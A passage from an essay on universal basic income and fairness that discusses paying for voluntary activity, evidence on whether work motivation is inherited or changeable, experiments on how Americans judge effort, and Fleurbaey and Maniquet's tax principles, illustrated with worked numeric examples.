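A scheme could keep the UBI unconditional, unlike a participation income, and pay extra for worthwhile activity, as the village did with the canal. The refugees were willing to work unpaid, which suggests that the extra pay need not be large. If a tenth of American adults each did 40 hours a month at 10 dollars an hour, the payments would come to about 130 billion dollars a year, or 4 percent of the cost of a 12,000-dollar UBI. Supervisors and materials would add to that.

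Ryan and Deci report that people who receive a reward for something they already enjoy often become less interested in doing it unpaid. If the village paid Ines by the hour for her paintings, she might come to treat painting as a job and stop when the payments ended. That is a reason to pay for things few people would do alone, such as clearing a canal, and not for hobbies. But a scheme that rewards only dull activities gives Owen a reason to get up without helping him find anything he likes.

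### Income without the jobs

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against guaranteed jobs in a 2018 essay, *Basic Income, Not Basic Jobs*. He argued that they would do nothing for disabled people who cannot work, and little for people who already spend their days looking after children or sick relatives. He also said that in an ordinary job, an employer can sack someone who makes everyone else's work impossible, and a worker can leave a cruel boss. Guaranteed jobs lack these safeguards, he argued, because a person with no other income would be left with nothing if they were sacked or quit. In his view most work is unpleasant, and a society rich enough to free people from it should not invent more.

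Most of these objections concern jobs offered in place of an income. A carer in the village would receive the 2,000 whether or not she worked on the canal. The foreman could send home a man who turned up drunk every morning, and the man would lose only his extra 5 an hour. Owen could leave if the foreman bullied him. The Austrian scheme avoided some of these problems by letting people refuse jobs and by adapting the jobs to them. That took a great deal of individual attention for 112 people, and a national programme might offer much cruder jobs.

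Alexander's doubt about invented work is harder to answer. The refugees believed charities needed their data, and the Austrian participants could see that the museum looked better. If a robot could restore the canal in an afternoon, Owen would know the village was keeping the robot away for his benefit. He might feel looked after rather than needed, and feeling valued seemed to be what helped in both trials. Care work could avoid this problem if the people receiving care want a human to provide it, but not everyone is suited to the work.

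Korinek and Juelfs would use public money to encourage work only if people underestimate what a job does for them, or if their working helps others, for example by keeping society stable. Otherwise, people who value the benefits of a job will accept lower pay to get them, as the refugees did. But somebody has to provide the job. The refugees could work for nothing only because researchers had designed the task, printed the sheets and checked them every week. A private firm would have no reason to go to that trouble once machines were cheaper, even if its workers asked for no pay.

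Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that society will eventually find other sources of structure and meaning. The idea has some merit, because jobs provide these only as a side effect, and many do so badly. A choir or an amateur football league also has a timetable, members who notice when someone is missing, and some prestige for those who do well. People can value these activities without pretending that machines couldn't do better, just as runners don't mind that cars are faster.

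The evidence on such substitutes is encouraging but comes mostly from older people. Chan and colleagues report that older adults who volunteer have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, that the benefits appear at about one hour a week, and that more than two hours adds little. If a few hours were enough, replacing what jobs provide besides pay would cost much less than replacing the jobs. But healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which could explain part of the difference. It is also unclear whether joining a choir would make a 30-year-old father feel more respected by his family, as a job did for the men in the camp.

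Clubs also depend on people turning up by choice, so they work least well for those who find that hardest. Owen might never go to a first rehearsal, and Tess almost certainly wouldn't. The village could borrow the shrinking subsidy from the Austrian scheme, paying newcomers for a few months to attend any club they liked, then reducing the payment and stopping it. If Owen kept going, he would have needed only a push to start. If he dropped out when the money ended, the village would have to decide whether to keep paying him, and whether it owed the same to everyone who asked.

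## Whether motivation is a matter of luck, and what a tax system can do about it

How long the village should keep paying Owen depends partly on whether he could change. The fairness argument assumes that nobody chooses what motivates them to work, and Cohen and Arneson both ask what a person could have avoided or could now overcome. Psychologists have some evidence on whether people can change what motivates them.

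### What twin studies measure

Researchers estimate how much genes account for differences between people by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason. In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores for diligence correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.20, heritability is 2 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 40 percent.

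Estimates for conscientiousness, the trait of being organised, reliable and hard-working, are close to that. Jang, Livesley and Vernon (1996), in *Heritability of the Big Five Personality Dimensions and Their Facets*, estimated its heritability at 44 percent from about 250 pairs of twins. Rimfeld, Kovas and colleagues (2016), in *True Grit and Genetics*, studied about 2,300 pairs of British 16-year-olds and estimated heritability at 37 percent for perseverance and 20 percent for sticking to the same interests. Liking the work itself seems about as heritable. Kovas, Garon-Carrier and colleagues (2015), in *Why children differ in motivation to learn*, used data on nearly 13,000 twins in six countries and estimated that genes accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in how much children enjoyed school subjects and how good they thought they were at them.

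These figures describe differences within a group, so they do not mean that Tess's genes explain 40 percent of her idleness or that she chose the other 60 percent. That 60 percent covers everything else that makes twins differ, such as a good teacher, an illness, a friend, or a mistake in filling in the questionnaire. The calculation has no separate category for choice. If one twin decided at 15 to work harder and kept it up, the difference would count as environment. If an inherited temperament had led both identical twins to make that decision, it would count as genes. Twin studies therefore cannot show how much of their motivation people choose, but they make it hard to believe that everyone starts with the same capacity for effort.

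The estimates could be too high, because people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Heritability is also a poor guide to whether a trait can change. Height is about 80 percent heritable, yet adults in much of Europe are roughly ten centimetres taller than adults were about a century ago, because they ate better as children and were ill less often. If every child had an equally good school, the heritability of diligence would probably go up, since fewer environmental differences would remain.

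### Schools and managers that changed people's effort

*Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better* (Alan, Boneva and Ertac, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Turkish primary schools. Teachers in the chosen schools taught children that ability grows with effort and that setbacks are normal. Afterwards these children were more likely than others to work at getting better at a difficult task and to succeed at it. Two and a half years later they scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in maths, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

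Adults respond to their surroundings too. *Training corporate managers to adopt a more autonomy-supportive motivating style toward employees* (Hardré and Reeve, 2009) reports a trial in which 25 managers at a large American company were trained to explain their requests and take employees' views into account. Five weeks later, their employees reported more autonomous motives than employees under untrained managers, though the trial was small and the follow-up short. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) uses records from French supermarkets where cashiers worked under different managers on different days. Minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly on days with a manager biased against minorities, but outperformed their colleagues on days with an unbiased one. The cashiers' temperaments are unlikely to have changed from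 day to day, so poor effort at work may be due more to the workplace than to the person.

Motivation, then, seems largely unchosen but open to change, and much of the change depends on other people. A child can't pick a better school, and Tess can't assign herself a better manager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about children who become more motivated in stimulating surroundings, since they rarely decide where they grow up. Cohen's rule is that society should pay for a remedy when that is cheaper than compensating someone indefinitely. This favours acting early, through schools, and offering adults help before judging them. An adult who turns down a good offer weakens her claim, though not by much if turning things down is part of the problem. In an economy without jobs, there would be no point in teaching people to be keener employees, but teaching them to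 start and finish things on their own might help them a great deal.

Even if motivation were entirely a matter of luck, that alone would not justify equality. The philosopher Susan Hurley imagines two people stranded by chance on separate islands, one fertile and one barren. If somebody drops fertiliser on the barren island until both are equally well off, neither person controlled that outcome, so the equality is as much a matter of luck as the inequality was. Luck egalitarians answer that they already regard equality as the fair starting point and use luck only to decide which departures from it are unjust. The claim that nobody chose their motivation will therefore persuade only people who accept that starting point.

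### How people judge effort

Most Americans don't seem to reason as luck egalitarians do. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre 2023) reports experiments with about 9,000 Americans on whether they make allowances for circumstances that discourage effort.

Andre hired people online to look up email addresses, which takes about two minutes per address and needs time rather than skill. A lottery set each worker's pay at 50 cents or 10 cents an address. Then 653 members of the public, whom Andre calls spectators, each saw a pair of workers, one on the high rate and one on the low, and decided how to divide the pair's combined earnings.

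The experiment had two versions. In one, the workers learned their rate only after they had finished, so both had faced the same incentive. In the other, they knew their rate before they started, and workers on 50 cents looked up 16.8 addresses on average, while workers on 10 cents looked up only 5. Spectators judged the same task counts in both versions, so if they made allowance for discouragement, they would give the low-rate worker a larger share when the rates were known in advance.

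Spectators corrected for the unequal rates, but they did not give the low-rate worker a larger share when both workers had known their rates than when neither had. Without the spectators' intervention, the low-rate worker would have received 31.9 percent of the money. They raised this to 44.1 percent when neither worker had known and 43.6 percent when both had. The sample was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points.

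Spectators understood how strongly the pay rate affected effort. They guessed that workers did 3.46 times as many tasks at the higher rate, and the true figure was 3.33. Another group read a reminder of the effect, with comments from workers, just before deciding, and still gave 43.5 percent. But spectators had no proof of how the particular worker they were judging would have responded to higher pay. In a further experiment with 945 people, Andre told some spectators that the low-rate worker would have matched the other one if paid 50 cents. These spectators gave that worker 9.7 points more, almost doubling the share. Without that information, spectators treated the worker as if more money would have made no difference.

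Proof did not move everyone. From decisions in which spectators knew what the worker would have done, Andre estimates four groups:

| View of a fair reward | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Pay for the work people actually did | 40% |
| Pay for the work they would have done in equal circumstances | 28% |
| Leave earnings as they are | 16% |
| Split the money equally | 15% |

The pattern held in stories closer to ordinary life. In one, a boss has never promoted an employee of color. A Black employee does not try for a promotion, while a white colleague tries and gets it, along with a $10,000 bonus. Respondents gave the Black employee 14 percent of the bonus on average. In a separate survey, 81 percent called the unequal circumstances unfair, but 96 percent called the unequal outcome fair.

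The public may have even less sympathy for someone who simply dislikes work. Andre varied workers' pay and background but not their temperament. The 28 percent who correct for circumstances would correct for a low piece rate, but they consider a person's own taste for work a fair reason to earn less. Andre notes that such tastes also come from nature or upbringing but does not pursue the point. In the closest test, Andre told spectators that the workers had found the job either entertaining or tedious, and this did not noticeably change how they rewarded effort. That result is discouraging for Cohen's view that dreary hours can give someone a claim, though Andre did not pair a worker who enjoyed the job with one who hated it.

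These findings bear on which policies could win a vote, but they don't show that the majority is right. Two of the smaller experiments offer some hope to people who want to compensate bad luck. Spectators made more allowance for the low-rate worker when the other worker had selfishly taken the better rate. Spectators also did so when handing out an unexpected 20-dollar bonus rather than moving money one worker had already earned. Paying a dividend from a public wealth fund is like handing out the bonus, while taxing wages is like moving the earnings. If the result carries over to national politics, the same payment might be more popular when it comes from a fund than from a wage tax.

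### Two fair principles that collide

Even if everyone agreed that talent is luck and that hours of work are a choice, a government would have trouble acting on that view. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, set out two principles that together seem to capture it. Under compensation, people with the same preferences should end up equally well off, whatever their talent. Under what they call laissez-faire, the state should give people of equal talent the same transfer, or charge them the same tax, however many hours they choose to work. They cite surveys that show substantial support for combining the two.

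Ana and Ben can each earn 10 an hour, and Carla and Dan can each earn 20. Ana and Carla work 8 hours, while Ben and Dan work 4. Ana earns 80, Ben 40, Carla 160 and Dan 80, for a total of 360. For simplicity, we assume that their hours don't respond to taxes.

Under full compensation for talent, everyone earns the same for an hour of work. The average hour is worth 15, so Ana and Carla end up with 120 each, and Ben and Dan with 60 each. Ana then receives a transfer of 40 and Ben 20. But Ana and Ben have the same talent, so under laissez-faire they should receive the same transfer.

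No other division avoids this. If Ana and Ben receive equal transfers, she stays 40 ahead of him, as she was before. If Carla and Dan pay equal taxes, she stays 80 ahead of him. Compensation requires Ana's income to equal Carla's and Ben's to equal Dan's, which is impossible when the two gaps differ.

The conflict arises because talent multiplies effort. If talent instead brought a fixed bonus of 40 however long a person worked, the four would earn 80, 40, 120 and 80. Taking 20 from each talented person and giving 20 to each of the others would satisfy both principles, with 100 for each long day and 60 for each short one. In most jobs, though, someone with a higher wage earns more for each extra hour. Liberal egalitarianism is the view that society should remove inequalities people did not choose and hold them responsible for the rest. *A Liberal Egalitarian Paradox* (Cappelen and Tungodden,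 2006) proves a related result, that no robust system of rewards can meet both a minimal egalitarian requirement and a minimal liberal one.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet choose which principle to relax. One method pays every hour of work at a reference wage and divides whatever is left equally. It compensates fully for talent, but guarantees equally talented people the same transfer only if their own wage equals the reference wage. The other method gives everyone of the same talent the same transfer, and sets the transfers so that everyone who works a reference number of hours has the same income. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm defended a version of this second method, arguing that everyone owes the community the product of a certain amount of their time.

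| | Ana (10 an hour, 8 hours) | Ben (10 an hour, 4 hours) | Carla (20 an hour, 8 hours) | Dan (20 an hour, 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 80 | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| Reference wage of 15 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Reference wage of 10 | 110 | 70 | 110 | 70 |
| Equal at 4 hours | 100 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Equal at 8 hours | 120 | 80 | 120 | 40 |

In the last row, Dan pays 40 in tax because of what he could earn in a full day, and ends up with half as much as Ben, who works the same hours. A talented person who finds work dreary does worst under this rule. Lowering the reference wage instead helps both people who work short hours.

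Lowering the reference wage is also a way to allow for unchosen motivation. Fleurbaey and Maniquet keep it between the lowest and highest wages in the population, because they hold people responsible for their preferences. Someone who thinks hours are partly a matter of luck could set it at 5, so that people who work a long day end up with 100 and people who work a short one with 80. At zero, everyone would get 90, even though Ana and Carla work twice as long as the others. Economists in this tradition have been reluctant to go further and treat a person's taste for work as a handicap. That would mean judging Ben's life by the preferences he would have had with a different upbringing, and overriding the ones he has.

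### What the tax office can see

All these schemes need officials to know how much each person can earn in an hour, but in practice they see yearly earnings. Ana and Dan both earn 80, but she worked 8 hours and he worked 4 at twice the wage. Full compensation would give her 40 and take 20 from him, but an income tax must treat them the same. Officials could ask about hours, but Dan would gain by claiming he worked 8, and his employer might be willing to confirm this.

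Suppose the four adopt a UBI of 30 each and pay for it with a one-third tax on earnings. The table compares this with a scheme that gives everyone a grant of 10 and taxes only earnings above 80, at 50 percent.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 80 | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| Gain or loss, grant of 30 | +3.3 | +16.7 | −23.3 | +3.3 |
| Gain or loss, grant of 10 | +10 | +10 | −30 | +10 |

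Under the larger grant, Ana gains 3.3 and Ben gains 16.7, five times as much, though they have the same talent and she works twice as long. These figures illustrate Elster's complaint about the industrious and the lazy, and here the low-paid worker has more reason to complain than the rich one. Ana and Ben receive the same grant, but the tax costs her 26.7 and him 13.3. If the 30 came from machines that nobody in the group had built, each person would gain 30, much as Van Parijs's Crazy and Lazy each get a share of the land. That would treat people of equal talent alike, but it would not compensate for differences in talent, and Carla would still be 80 ahead of Ana.

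The smaller grant follows a rule that Fleurbaey and Maniquet derive for a government that sees only earnings. The rule gives priority to the worst-off and measures how well off people are using the lowest wage as the reference. By that measure, the worst-off person is a low-paid worker who receives the smallest net payment. If Ana gets 3.3 while Ben gets 16.7, the government can cut his payment to 3.3, leave her no worse off, and use the savings to raise everyone's payment. It can repeat this until all low earners receive the same amount. So nobody pays tax on earnings up to what the lowest-paid person could make by working full time, which is 80 here. Everyone below that line gets the same payment, including people who do not work.

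Above the line, the government raises as much as it can. In the simplest case, Fleurbaey and Maniquet give the tax rate T′ on an extra dollar at income y as

T′ / (1 − T′) = (1 − F) / (ε × y × f)

Here F is the share of people who earn less than y, f measures how many earn about y, and ε is the percentage by which earnings fall when people keep 1 percent less of each extra dollar. The rate is high where many people earn more than y, because they all pay it, and low where many people earn about y, because it discourages them from earning more. If (1 − F) / (y × f) is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, the right-hand side equals 2 and the rate is 67 percent. If people respond twice as strongly, the rate is 50 percent. So under this rule low earners receive a grant and pay no tax, but people just above them are taxed heavily. The grant may also be modest. Among these four people, only Carla earns more than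 80, and even a 100 percent tax on her earnings above 80 would fund a grant of only 20 each.

A slightly different idea of fairness favors a wage subsidy over a grant. *Fair Income Tax* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006) starts from a mild preference for equality and a ban on redistribution when everyone has the same talent. It derives a test that compares tax systems by the highest average tax rate anyone on a low income pays, and the system where that rate is lowest is best. A net payment counts as a negative rate. With the UBI of 30, the highest rate is minus 4 percent, for Ana and Dan. With the grant of 10, it is minus 12.5 percent, so the smaller grant ranks higher. A wage subsidy of 15 percent for everyone who earns up to 80, funded by taking 30 from Carla, ranks higher still, at minus 15 percent, but it gives nothing to someone with no earnings.

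### When there are no hours to work

These results assume that people can work as many hours as they like at their own wage. If machines did all the work and nobody earned anything, the two principles would no longer conflict, because dividing the machines' income equally would give the same transfer to people of equal talent and the same income to everyone.

Some people will find that nobody wants to hire them at any wage they could live on. If an hour of their work is worth nothing, the lowest wage in the population is zero, and the lowest-paid person could earn nothing even by working full time. The tax-free band in Fleurbaey and Maniquet's rule then disappears, and the formula for higher incomes applies from the first dollar. The rule now calls for the largest grant that taxes can sustain. The same principle therefore supports a modest payment while everyone can find work and a large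 UBI once some people cannot, with the same assumptions about responsibility.

Rationed hours are a harder case. Suppose Ana's employer cuts her day from 8 hours to 4. She then earns 40, like Ben, and her tax return doesn't show that she wanted to work longer. Her wage subsidy would fall from 12 to 6 when she needed it most. Under the one-third tax, total earnings of 320 would pay for a grant of 26.7, and she would finish with 53.3 instead of 83.3. But her net gain from the tax and grant would rise from 3.3 to 13.3, because her tax bill would halve while the grant would shrink only slightly.

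The public might not notice the difference between Ana and Ben either. Andre cites research in which people rewarded work even when chance had decided who got the opportunity to do it. But spectators were willing to compensate a worker once they knew what that worker would have done in different circumstances. Ana could provide similar evidence because her employer has a record of the hours it cut, and a government could use that record to top up her pay. A 23-year-old whom nobody has ever hired has no such record. Tess, who has stopped applying for jobs, could not prove what she would have done in different circumstances, and she may not know.
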